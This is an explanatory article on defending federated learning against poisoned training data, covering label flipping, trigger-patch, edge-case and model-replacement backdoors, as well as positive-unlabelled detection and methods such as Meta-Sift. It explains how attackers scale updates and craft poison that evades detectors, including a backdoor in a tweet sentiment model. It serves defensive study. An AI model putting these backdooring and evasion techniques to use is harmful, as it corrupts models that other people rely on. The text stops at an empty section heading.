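# Identifying poisoned training samples in federated learning with few labels and client reweighting

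## What the server sees and what a poisoned example does

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which combines the models it receives into one global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data such as typed messages and photographs, which are often too private or too bulky to collect. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank all use it.

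In federated learning, the server never receives the training examples and so cannot check them. Anyone who controls a client's data, or the client itself, can therefore train unwanted behaviour into the global model. One defence gives the server its own small collection of examples, only a few of which are known to be clean, and trains a detector to find the poisoned ones among the rest. The server then uses the detector's results to decide how much weight to give each client. What this defence can do depends on what the clients and server exchange in an ordinary round of training.

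### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each of these clients makes a few training passes over its own examples and returns the altered list. The server then averages the lists, with more say for clients that hold more data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

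w′ = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · (wᵢ − w)

Here w is the old global model, w′ is the new one, wᵢ is the model that client i returns, nᵢ is the number of examples client i holds, and n is the total number of examples over all clients in the round. Client i's update is wᵢ − w, and its client weight is nᵢ / n. The client weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 1.00, and three clients:

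| Client | Examples | Weight | Model returned | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 1.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.20 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

The last column sums to +0.07, so the new global model is 1.07. Client C pulled against the other two, and the server has only three returned models and three counts to work out why. It also has to trust the counts, since it cannot open the datasets. C's owner may photograph unusual things, or somebody may have changed C's labels. Disagreement alone cannot show which, because client datasets normally differ for innocent reasons. McMahan and colleagues treat such heterogeneous data as a defining feature of the setting, in which no single user's data represent the population.

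Real updates contain millions of numbers, but McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it and will generally contain much less. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic form of the averaging step, the server receives the combined result but cannot examine any one client's model. A defence that evaluates clients one by one therefore normally requires giving up this layer of privacy. The server may also rarely receive updates from a given client. Khan and colleagues distinguish deployments across up to about a hundred institutions, where every institution takes part in every round, from deployments across thousands to billions of devices, where only a tiny fraction takes part in each round.

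### Poisoned examples, backdoors and edge cases

A poisoned example is a training example whose input or label someone has altered to make the model misbehave. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label on a photograph of a car to "bird" and leaves the photograph as it is. In a trigger-patch attack, the attacker changes the label and also pastes a small coloured patch onto the car, so that the model learns to answer "bird" when the patch is present. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the input but not the label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of malware classifiers, where attackers can submit program files to a shared platform and the labels then come from antivirus signatures.

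Some attackers try to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls an availability attack. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. These inputs may or may not carry a trigger such as the patch.

An edge-case attack is a backdoor that uses no artificial trigger and targets rare, natural-looking inputs that ordinary data hardly cover. Wang and colleagues define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs x have probability P(x) ≤ p under the data distribution, for some small p > 0. They exclude p = 0 because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect.

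For their best-known case, they downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and shrank them to the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes that include "airplane" and "truck". They used 196 photographs for training and 49 for testing, then added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which made 784 training and 196 test images. They labelled every image "truck". CIFAR-10 has many aeroplanes but none in Southwest's livery. The simulated federation had 200 clients, ten of them active in each round, and started from a model that was already 77.68% accurate.

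When the attacking client trains on one of these photographs, the training step adjusts the parameters to make "truck" a more probable answer for that picture and similar ones. The attacker also trains on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, which preserves the model's other behaviour and makes the update look less unusual. The server then averages the update into the model, giving it a small weight. In later rounds the honest clients train on their own data, which contains no Southwest planes, so little in their updates pushes the parameters back. Consistent with this, the attack weakened when Wang and colleagues gave some of the Southwest photographs to honest clients with the correct label, although it stayed fairly strong even when honest clients held half of them. The attack declined in the same way on the study's other four tasks, which covered handwriting, a larger image collection,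 tweets and next-word prediction.

Attacking rare inputs also takes fewer clients. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes label-flipping work in which the attacker hijacks 10% to 40% of clients. Wang and colleagues report that 0.5% to 1% of clients was enough for edge cases.

### Poisoned data or a hostile client

Whoever labelled those planes "truck" may have controlled only the labelled photographs, or the client's software too. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) compare these two threat models in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. Under data poisoning, a client follows the prescribed training procedure on a corrupted dataset. A Byzantine client can send the server anything, regardless of its data. The Byzantine model therefore includes every data-poisoning attack, because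 a Byzantine client can send exactly what poisoned data would have produced.

An attacker who can send any model has much more freedom than one who can only poison data. Suppose client C in the table wants the global model to become 0.50. Honest training on bad data left the global model far from that value. But C can multiply its update by n / nᵢ = 10 and return −4.00 instead of 0.50. Its contribution becomes −0.50 and the new global model is 0.62. It would be exactly 0.50 if A and B had already settled and sent no change. This is called model replacement. A server can shrink updates that are too long, but the attacker can then train a model that stays within the limit. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker. With careful tuning, attackers who could send any model got past every defence in the comparison. An attacker limited to poisoned data failed on the aeroplane task against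 Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, but it still got past a limit on update length.

The difference matters even more for checks on the client's own device. An honest client with poisoned data still runs the server's software, so the server can have it screen its examples before training. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in the earlier version of the same paper, analyse such a scheme. Each honest client computes a gradient (the direction in which an example pushes the parameters) for every example it holds, discards the most extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The server then trims again across clients. A Byzantine client can skip the screening and report no problems, so local checks help only against poisoned data held by honest clients.

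Server-side weighting can't reduce the influence of a client's poisoned examples without also reducing the influence of its good ones. For example, an honest client might have 1,000 photographs, 50 of them poisoned. The server's weight multiplies the client's whole update, so halving the weight also halves the influence of the 950 good photographs. A check on the device could drop the 50 poisoned photographs and keep the rest.

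It might seem wasteful to prepare for Byzantine clients if most real attackers only touch data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for the class of problems they study, it is not. Let f of n clients be wholly corrupt, and let b of the m examples on each remaining client be corrupt as well. The unavoidable error is then of the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ)

where ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another, σ² how much gradients differ between examples on the same client, and μ how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. No method can beat this order of error even if the f clients merely have poisoned data, and the two-stage trimming reaches it even if they are Byzantine. The formula also shows why heterogeneous data help an attacker who owns whole clients: ζ² multiplies only the first term.

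This theorem has two limits. It covers attackers who want to raise the overall error, and Farhadkhani and colleagues leave attacks on chosen inputs, including backdoors, to future work. It also covers error on the training data, not on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how well the trained model generalizes to new data and found that Byzantine failures can do more damage than data poisoning. For convex losses and one near-optimal aggregation rule, the damage grows like f/(n − f) under data poisoning and at least like √(f/(n − 2f)) under Byzantine failures once corrupt clients approach half the total. With f = 49 corrupt clients out of n = 100, and ignoring constants, these expressions equal 0.96 and 4.9. Part of the reason is that a client with poisoned data uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while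 a Byzantine client can watch the others and change its message each round.

### Three places to look for evidence

Khan and colleagues classify known defences partly by what information the server has and partly by the stage at which each defence acts. Their scheme suggests three places where evidence of poisoned examples might be found.

The examples on the clients' devices are the most direct evidence of poisoning. However, only the client can read its own examples, and a dishonest client can misreport the result of any check.

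Unless secure aggregation is used, the server sees each client's update as part of normal training, and most of the defences that Khan and colleagues list process these updates before averaging. An update can show that a client differs from the others, but this is weak evidence of poisoning when rare honest data produce the same difference. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled images of Southwest planes to ten honest clients and tracked which updates Krum accepted. Krum never chose an update from the attacker or from any of those ten clients. Searching the finished global model for a backdoor is also difficult. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a neural network labels every possible input correctly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected.

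The remaining option is a defence set, a collection of examples held by the server, some clean and some poisoned, most of them not marked as either. The server can look at their inputs and labels directly, and no client can interfere. But a detector run on a defence set marks only the server's examples. It can limit the effect of poisoned client data only indirectly, through the client weights. If the detector marks a Southwest plane labelled "truck" as poisoned, the server can try each client's model on that picture and give less weight to a client whose model classifies it as a truck. The mislabelled photographs stay in the client's training data, and the client will train on them again the next time the server picks it. *A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) presents DataDefense, a joint method that takes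 this approach.

The approach also depends on the defence set containing examples similar to the attack. Purohit and colleagues assume that an administrator can often anticipate the target and collect or generate suitable examples. This assumption is plausible when the target is a politician's face before an election, but less plausible when it is one airline's livery.

### Two measures of the damage

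Researchers judge a defence by whether it keeps model accuracy high and attack success rate low. Model accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attack test inputs, such as the 196 held-out Southwest images, that the model labels as the attacker wants.

An attack can succeed every time while the model stays accurate on other inputs. Purohit and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds with a model-replacement attacker and no defence. On tweets, where the attacker wanted the model to class praise of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, the model was 80.00% accurate and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. With a trigger patch on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with a hundred classes, accuracy was 63.55% and the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. The Southwest attack succeeded on 129 of the 196 images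 (65.82%), in a model with 86.02% accuracy.

The two scores are compatible because they come from different inputs. If a share q of the ordinary test set sets off the backdoor, and the model's other answers stay the same, accuracy can fall by at most q. For Southwest planes in CIFAR-10, q is zero. Even if a tester added all 196 attack images to 10,000 ordinary ones and the model misclassified them all, an accuracy of 86.0% would fall only to 84.4%, a drop that is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

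An availability attack, by contrast, usually shows up in the standard performance figures, as NIST notes. Monitoring accuracy therefore gives a server some protection against availability attacks but almost none against backdoors. The server can't simply monitor the attack success rate instead. It can compute accuracy from any labelled test set it owns, but to compute attack success it must already have inputs of the kind the attacker chose and the label the attacker wants for them.

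## What a few trusted examples can establish

Somebody has to check each label in a server's defence set by hand, so the server's owner must first choose which examples to label. A set of poisoned examples covers only attacks that someone has already recognised. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where blocklists tend to contain widely known types of malicious data. Clean examples are easier to get, since the owner can take and label a few photographs or check existing ones. Backdoor detectors for centralised training often use clean examples too. The detector in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) needs a small clean set with at least one example per class, and the one in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting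 Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) needs a clean set much smaller than the poisoned dataset.

Learning from a few trusted examples and a large unlabelled mixture is a standard problem called positive-unlabelled learning. The "positive" class is the one with known members, which here is the clean samples.

### From a ratio to a probability

Let x stand for a whole example, input and label together, since a picture of a plane labelled "truck" is suspicious only as a pair. Let π be the true poisoned share of the defence set. The density of examples in the defence set is then

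p_mix(x) = (1 − π) · p_clean(x) + π · p_poison(x)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is clean is the first term divided by the total. Subtracting that from one gives

P(poisoned given x) = 1 − (1 − π) · p_clean(x) / p_mix(x)

The density of poisoned examples no longer appears in the equation. The trusted examples are a sample from p_clean and the defence set is a sample from p_mix, so the server can estimate everything on the right-hand side except π without any known poisoned examples.

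| Density ratio p_clean / p_mix | P(poisoned) with the true π = 0.2 | P(poisoned) with π wrongly set to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

A ratio of 1.25 is the highest possible when π = 0.2, because the mixture density is always at least 0.8 times the clean density. Examples with that ratio are certainly clean, yet the wrong π gives them a one-in-eight chance of being poisoned. It also moves the example with ratio 0.70 across the 50% line, but the order of the rows stays the same. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) makes the general point that ranking examples doesn't require knowing the class share.

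A defender who wants to mark examples does need it. The poisoned fraction β is the defender's setting for π, and it fixes how far down the ranking the marking goes. If 200 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, β = 0.3 puts at least 100 clean examples among those marked as poisoned, and β = 0.1 leaves at least 100 poisoned ones among those treated as clean. (Tests of the joint method, described later, measure what such an error costs.)

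Estimating the density of photographs directly is very hard, so Elkan and Noto train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. Suppose the server picks 40 trusted examples at random from the 800 clean ones. Every clean example has a 5% chance of being trusted. If the classifier gives examples like x a 5% chance of being trusted, x is certainly clean. If it gives them 1%, x is clean with probability 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 and poisoned with probability 0.8. The server doesn't know the 5%, but can estimate it by averaging the classifier's output on held-out trusted examples. In a synthetic illustration, Elkan and Noto obtained 0.1928 from 20 such examples, where the true value was 0.2. This estimate is right only if clean and poisoned examples do not overlap.

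Taking the trusted examples out of the mixture raises the share of poisoned examples in it. Removing 40 leaves 200 poisoned examples among 960, or 20.8%, which hardly matters, but removing 400 would raise the share to 33.3%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that methods designed for separately collected samples did significantly worse when experimenters ignored this shift.

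### Recovering the poisoned share

Much of this literature takes the class share as given. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still does so, and notes that other methods can estimate the share first. A defender rarely knows the share, and the data alone are not always enough to determine it. If 20% of the defence set is poisoned, as before, the same trusted examples and the same mixture would also fit a defence set in which 30% is poisoned and a third of the poisoned examples look exactly like clean ones. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this argument.

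The usual solution is to assume irreducibility. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines this as the condition that the unknown class is not itself a mixture containing the known class. In practice, some region of the data must have no poisoned examples, or vanishingly few relative to clean ones. The density ratio reaches its maximum, 1 / (1 − π), in that region, so the defender can solve for π. For example, a maximum of 1.25 gives π = 0.2.

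A backdoor with a single target label often leaves a region that contains only clean examples. If the attacker labels every poisoned example "truck", then every example labelled "frog" is clean. If frogs make up 10% of the clean data, they make up 8% of a defence set that is one-fifth poisoned, and the ratio of the two shares is 10 / 8 = 1.25.

On average, 40 trusted examples contain only four frogs, so chance can change the estimate of π a lot. The estimate is −7% if they contain three frogs and 36% if they contain five. Pooling all nine labels other than "truck" makes the estimate much more stable. The expected count is then 36, and the estimate is 18% if the count is 35 and 22% if it is 37.

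The defender usually doesn't know the target label, so Garg and colleagues use a classifier to find a group of examples that are almost all clean. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, scores held-out trusted and unmarked examples by how clean they look. For each possible threshold, it estimates the clean share of the unmarked examples by dividing the fraction of unmarked examples above the threshold by the fraction of trusted examples above it. A higher threshold gives a purer group but fewer examples, so the method uses the threshold with the lowest upper confidence bound on this quotient. If the unmarked examples above some threshold are all clean, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller sample's size.

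If the group is not pure and contains some poisoned examples, the method underestimates the poisoned share. For example, if 20% of the mixture is poisoned and the group contains half of the clean examples and a tenth of the poisoned ones, it holds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of the mixture. Dividing by the clean fraction gives 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84, so the estimated poisoned share is 16% instead of 20%. An attacker can lower the estimate further by making poisoned examples resemble clean data in every region. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) proves that the share is still recoverable if the purity of the purest region is known, but a defender facing an unknown attack has little basis for estimating that purity.

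Garg and colleagues tested a version that alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier, on data where the true share was 50%. The absolute error was 0.003 for telling handwritten ones from sevens. With a standard image network, it was 0.026 for two groups of CIFAR-10 classes and 0.078 for dogs against cats. With a simpler network, the error on the CIFAR-10 groups was 0.225. An error of 0.078 is tolerable when the true share is 50%, but if an error of that size carried over to a defence set that is 5% poisoned, it would be larger than the share being estimated.

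*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) covers the case where π is unknown. If some detector in the class under consideration makes no mistakes, the defender doesn't need π and can choose, from the detectors that accept every trusted example, the one that accepts the fewest unmarked examples. If every detector in the class makes some mistakes, and no further assumption holds, the best guarantee is an error rate at most max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π) times that of the best detector in the class. That factor is 4 when π = 0.2 and 99 when π = 0.01. A factor of 99 makes the guarantee useless in practice, because a detector that marks nothing would be wrong on only 1% of examples.

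### Counting misses without known poison

If the poisoned fraction π is known, a defender can also measure how much of the poison a detector catches. Suppose π = 0.2 and a detector marks 5% of held-out trusted examples and 20% of the whole defence set as poisoned. Clean examples account for 0.8 × 5 = 4 of those 20 percentage points. The other 16 points must come from poisoned examples, which make up 20% of the set, so the detector catches 16/20, or 80%, of the poison. If the defender wrongly set π to 0.3, the same observations would give 16.5/30, or 55%.

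*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) uses this subtraction to train a classifier. In the poisoning case, the training loss for missed poison is the loss from unmarked examples that the detector calls clean, minus (1 − π) times the same loss on trusted examples. A flexible neural network can make this computed loss negative, although a true loss can't be, by memorising the trusted examples as clean and calling everything else poisoned. When π = 0.2, this drives the computed loss towards −0.8. Kiryo and colleagues replace negative values with zero. They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The uncorrected method overfitted badly, while the corrected one ended with a lower test loss than either that method or ordinary training on a small, fully labelled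 set.

The experiments also tested the method with class shares set between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On handwritten digits, larger errors did more harm. On CIFAR-10, the largest overstatement gave the best result, probably because it further reduced overfitting. These results are weak reassurance for a defender because the known class made up 40% to 50% of the data. When 80% of the data are clean, overstating that share by a factor of 1.2 gives 96%, which cuts the assumed poisoned share from 20% to 4%.

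A defender who only wants to choose between two detectors does not need π. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend counting how often a detector ranks a held-out trusted example as cleaner than an unmarked one. They prove that the detector with the higher expected score on this test is also better at ranking clean examples above poisoned ones.

### When trusted examples are not typical

The calculations so far assume that every clean example was equally likely to become a trusted one, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random". Suppose the defence set contains correctly labelled Southwest planes, but the trusted examples come from a photo library that has none. The estimated density ratio for those planes is zero, so the formula gives them a 100% probability of being poisoned, whatever π is. The detector then rejects rare honest data, as Krum rejected the honest clients who held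 such planes.

Smaller distortions in the selection also cause errors. If it picks some kind of clean example half as often as it should, a ratio of 1.25 becomes 0.625, and an example that is certainly clean appears to have a 50% chance of being poisoned. Picking a kind of example too often can make the estimate of π too high. If frogs make up 12% of the trusted examples when they should make up 10%, the frog calculation gives 1 − 8/12 = 33% poisoned instead of 20%. A defender who collects the same number of trusted examples for every label will cause this error whenever the classes differ in size.

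One remedy is to give more weight to trusted examples that were unlikely to be selected. *PUe* (2026) takes this approach, which requires an estimate of each example's chance of selection. Other methods make assumptions about how the selection works, and Kumagai and colleagues report that the performance of these methods "drastically deteriorates" when the assumptions fail. Their own method requires a confidence score for each labelled example, such as the share of annotators who agreed on it, but only the order of the scores has to be right. It also requires every kind of example in the known class to have some chance of selection, since weighting can't make up for a kind that is missing entirely, such as the Southwest planes absent from the photo library.

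It is safer to draw examples at random from the defence set and have someone check them. With π = 0.2, checking 50 examples would find about ten poisoned ones. This provides some known poisoned examples and a direct estimate of π, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The check works only for poison that a person can recognise, such as a plane labelled "truck". Clean-label poison could pass the check and end up among the trusted examples.

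### The chance of missing the attack

None of this helps if the defence set contains no example of the attack. If a share π of the available data is poisoned and the server collects n examples at random, the chance of getting no poisoned example is (1 − π)ⁿ. That chance is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% for five examples when 20% of the data is poisoned, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for a hundred examples when 1% is poisoned.

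For a 95% chance of having at least one poisoned example, the server needs 14 examples when π, the poisoned share of the data, is 20%, 299 when it is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Edge-case attacks have values of π at the low end of this range. If 1% of clients are hostile and half of their data is poisoned, π is 0.5% (assuming clients of equal size) and the server needs 598 examples. One poisoned example may not be enough to train a detector. With β = 0.2, a detector will mark a fifth of the defence set as poisoned even if the whole set is clean.

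Purohit and colleagues propose deliberately collecting examples of the target they expect an attacker to choose, which avoids these odds if the guess is right. But the poisoned share of such a defence set can't be used to estimate how much of the clients' data is poisoned.

### When most of the data are bad

Other theoretical work examines what trusted data can do when bad data are in the majority and may take any form. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls this setting semi-verified learning. A learner receives n points, of which a share α are genuine and the rest are arbitrary, plus a small number of verified points. The learner has to estimate some property of the genuine distribution, such as its mean, but doesn't have to classify each point.

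Without verified points, a learner cannot reliably estimate the mean of the genuine data once half the data are bad, because an attacker can copy the genuine data and shift the copy elsewhere, leaving no way to tell which cluster is real. But an attacker with 80% of the points can make only about four convincing copies of a genuine 20%. A learner can therefore produce a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues show that the list needs only about 1/α entries, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. They expect a number of verified points proportional to the logarithm of the list's length to be enough to choose among the candidates. This is far fewer than the learner would need to estimate the mean from scratch.

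The result can be no better than the best candidate. For a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is on the order of σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the large errors of earlier semi-verified learners to the low accuracy of the lists they were built on.

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) applies the idea to federated learning without making a list. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title. Each client's gradient is one untrusted point, and the server computes its own gradient from a small clean dataset, which FLTrust also uses to judge clients. The server looks for directions in which the clients' gradients vary unusually widely and removes clients whose gradients lie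 far out in those directions. After several passes, it uses its own gradient in the few directions where the clients' gradients still vary most and the clients' average in all the others.

Suppose the true gradient is (1, 1). Two honest clients send this gradient, eight attackers send (9, 1), and the server's clean data give a noisy estimate of (1.3, 0.6). The clients disagree only in the first direction, so the server uses its own 1.3 there and the clients' 1.0 in the second, even if the filter removes nobody. The result, (1.3, 1.0), is closer to the true gradient than either source alone. Attackers who want to move the average far must spread the gradients out, and the server can use that spread to tell where to rely on its own data.

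With N clean examples at the server and n examples on each client, the error of the estimated gradient is of the order of

(σ/√α) · (1/√N + 1/√n)

where α is now the share of honest clients and σ bounds the spread of gradients between examples. For α = 0.2, N = 50 and n = 100, this is 0.54σ, ignoring constants. If the attacker can inspect all the honest gradients before choosing which clients to corrupt, n becomes αn and the figure rises to 0.82σ. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can beat these orders of error under the same assumptions. By contrast, the error from the clean data alone grows like σ√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters. That is 1.4σ for 100 parameters and 22σ for 25,000.

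The assumptions are demanding. All clients and the server must draw their data from the same distribution, which excludes heterogeneous data. The number of clients must grow in proportion to d/α, and the attacker must not see the clean dataset. The last condition is needed because, as Zhao and Wan show, an attacker who knows the mean of the clean data can reflect half of the honest gradients through it. If the true value is 1.0 and the clean data give 1.3, the fake cluster sits at 1.6, as far from 1.3 as the real one.

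Liu and colleagues tested their method with 500 clients, up to 400 of them hostile, and 50 clean examples. On linear regression with 20 parameters, it did about as well as older methods that use a clean dataset. It did better than they did with 50 and 100 parameters, and on handwritten digits with a small neural network. The theorems don't cover these tests. The network has about 25,000 parameters, so when 80% of clients are hostile, d/α is about 127,000 clients, but the tests used 500. With that share of hostile clients, the theorems also require the server to use its own gradient in more than 8/α = 40 directions, but the regression tests used five.

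The attackers in these tests sent random noise or reversed their gradients, which harms the model as a whole. A backdoor only has to change how the model labels certain inputs, such as images of Southwest planes. If none of the server's 50 clean examples resembles such a plane, the server's gradient will contain little information about how the model should label one.

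## Training a detector on data held in one place

A server can read every example in its defence set, so it can use detectors that researchers built for centralised training. Most of these detectors start with a model trained on all the data, clean and poisoned, and measure how that model responds to each example.

### Ranking examples by loss

The simplest such measure is the loss, which for a classifier is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's own label. Mislabelled examples tend to contradict the rest of the data, so a defender might mark the examples with the highest losses. Here are five invented examples, two of them poisoned:

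| Example | Label | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a trigger patch (poisoned) | bird | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary frog (clean) | frog | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary truck (clean) | truck | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Frog half hidden by leaves (clean) | frog | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Car without a patch (poisoned) | bird | 0.10 | 2.30 |

A defender who sets β = 0.4 marks the bottom two rows. The car without a patch is correctly marked, but the hidden frog is clean and just hard to recognise. The patched car has the lowest loss because its patch looks the same in every poisoned picture and always comes with the label "bird", which makes the patch easier for the model to learn than any real animal.

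A 2021 method called ABL reverses the ranking, treating examples with unusually low loss early in training as suspicious. In the table, that would catch the patched car, but it would also mark the ordinary frog and miss the car without a patch. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports results for ABL as a detector on CIFAR-10. ABL found 85% of images with a small patch, but only 28% of images slightly warped by the attacker. It found none of the images from Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger is faint noise that resembles features of the target class.

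The reversed ranking does even worse when the attacker only flips labels. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) flipped a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, then used this ranking to pick 1,000 supposedly clean images. About 90% of those images were mislabelled, 4.5 times as many as in a random selection. A defender who ranks by loss therefore has to know beforehand whether the poisoned samples will have high or low loss.

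### Why every detector needs an assumption

A better score cannot entirely remove this need. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model learned to treat hats as a sign of cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its answer towards "cat". But the same dataset could have arisen without an attack, if people had photographed cats wearing hats. A detector that sees only the dataset can't distinguish these two cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Some attacks also work without changing the training data. The same paper shows that adding a tennis ball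 to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and cites earlier work in which adding antlers led to the answer "deer" on CIFAR-10.

Trusted examples weaken this argument only for the features they cover. If 1% of clean cat pictures contain a hat, there is a 67% chance that 40 trusted cat pictures contain none. The argument would then still apply to hats, as it does to the Southwest planes missing from the photo library.

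Many older detectors assume that clean and poisoned examples form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, and attackers who know this can design poison that blends in. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training set contains k such examples. The strength of the feature is g(k + 1) − g(k). For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed improves the model's answers on that breed a lot, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger.

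To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained. In all eight experiments, the retrained model classified 83% to 85% of the triggered images correctly, compared with as few as 11% before. In one experiment the assumption failed at first because the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the data already contained so many triggers that one more made no difference. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed this.

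Few servers have enough compute for 100,000 training runs to check a defence set. Meta-Sift, ASSET and confusion training need far less, and each makes a different assumption.

### Meta-Sift: finding a clean subset

Meta-Sift is for defenders who have no trusted examples. Zeng and colleagues first measured how much one poisoned example in a trusted set affects detection. A detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its trusted examples were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

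People can't reliably provide a set that pure. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies to check sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of images with flipped labels, 11% of images with both a trigger and a wrong label, and more than 86% of clean-label poison. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. At these rates, about 1% of the images they accept would be poisoned, even if the poison were only flipped labels.

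Meta-Sift instead looks for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other:

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the examples z outside B

Here B is the part of the data used for training, θ(B) is the model that fits B best, and L is the loss. B must contain at least half the data and the same number of examples from each class.

Suppose ten pictures carry the label "bird" and two of them show cars. If B contains only the eight real birds, a model trained on B has a high loss on the two cars. If one car moves into B, the model begins to learn that cars can be "birds", and its loss on the other car falls. Putting the cars in B and the birds outside would also produce high losses, but the size requirement excludes this division. Meta-Sift therefore assumes that poisoned examples are a minority and that a model trained only on clean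 data fits them badly.

Testing every division is impossible, since even twenty examples can form two halves of ten in 184,756 ways. Meta-Sift replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight between 0 and 1 for each example, and finds the weights as follows:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight at 1.
2. Take a batch of examples and make a trial update of the classifier, counting each example's loss in proportion to its weight.
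3. Adjust a small second network, which turns an example's loss into a weight, so that the examples with low weights have high losses under the trial classifier.
4. Repeat the classifier's update with the new weights, then move to the next batch.
5. Do all this several times with different random seeds, and apply the results to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the data. Average the weights and keep the highest-weighted examples in each class.

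Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Some attacks poisoned 10% to 33% of the target class, and others poisoned 20% of the whole dataset. Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in each test, and none was poisoned. It took about 500 seconds, while methods that need a fully trained model took more than 5,400. The selection also stayed clean when the researchers altered the poisoned images to get higher weights from an earlier run of Meta-Sift.

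Meta-Sift's main weakness is the small size of its clean subset. Across different attacks and datasets, it was reliable for only about 5% of the data, or 50 examples in a defence set of 1,000. It can supply trusted examples, but another detector has to check the other 950.

Those 50 would not be a random sample of the clean data either. The objective rewards low weights for examples with high losses, so the selection favours typical pictures and would probably leave out a correctly labelled Southwest plane. An estimate of the poisoned share that relies on random selection would therefore be biased.

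### ASSET: opposed losses

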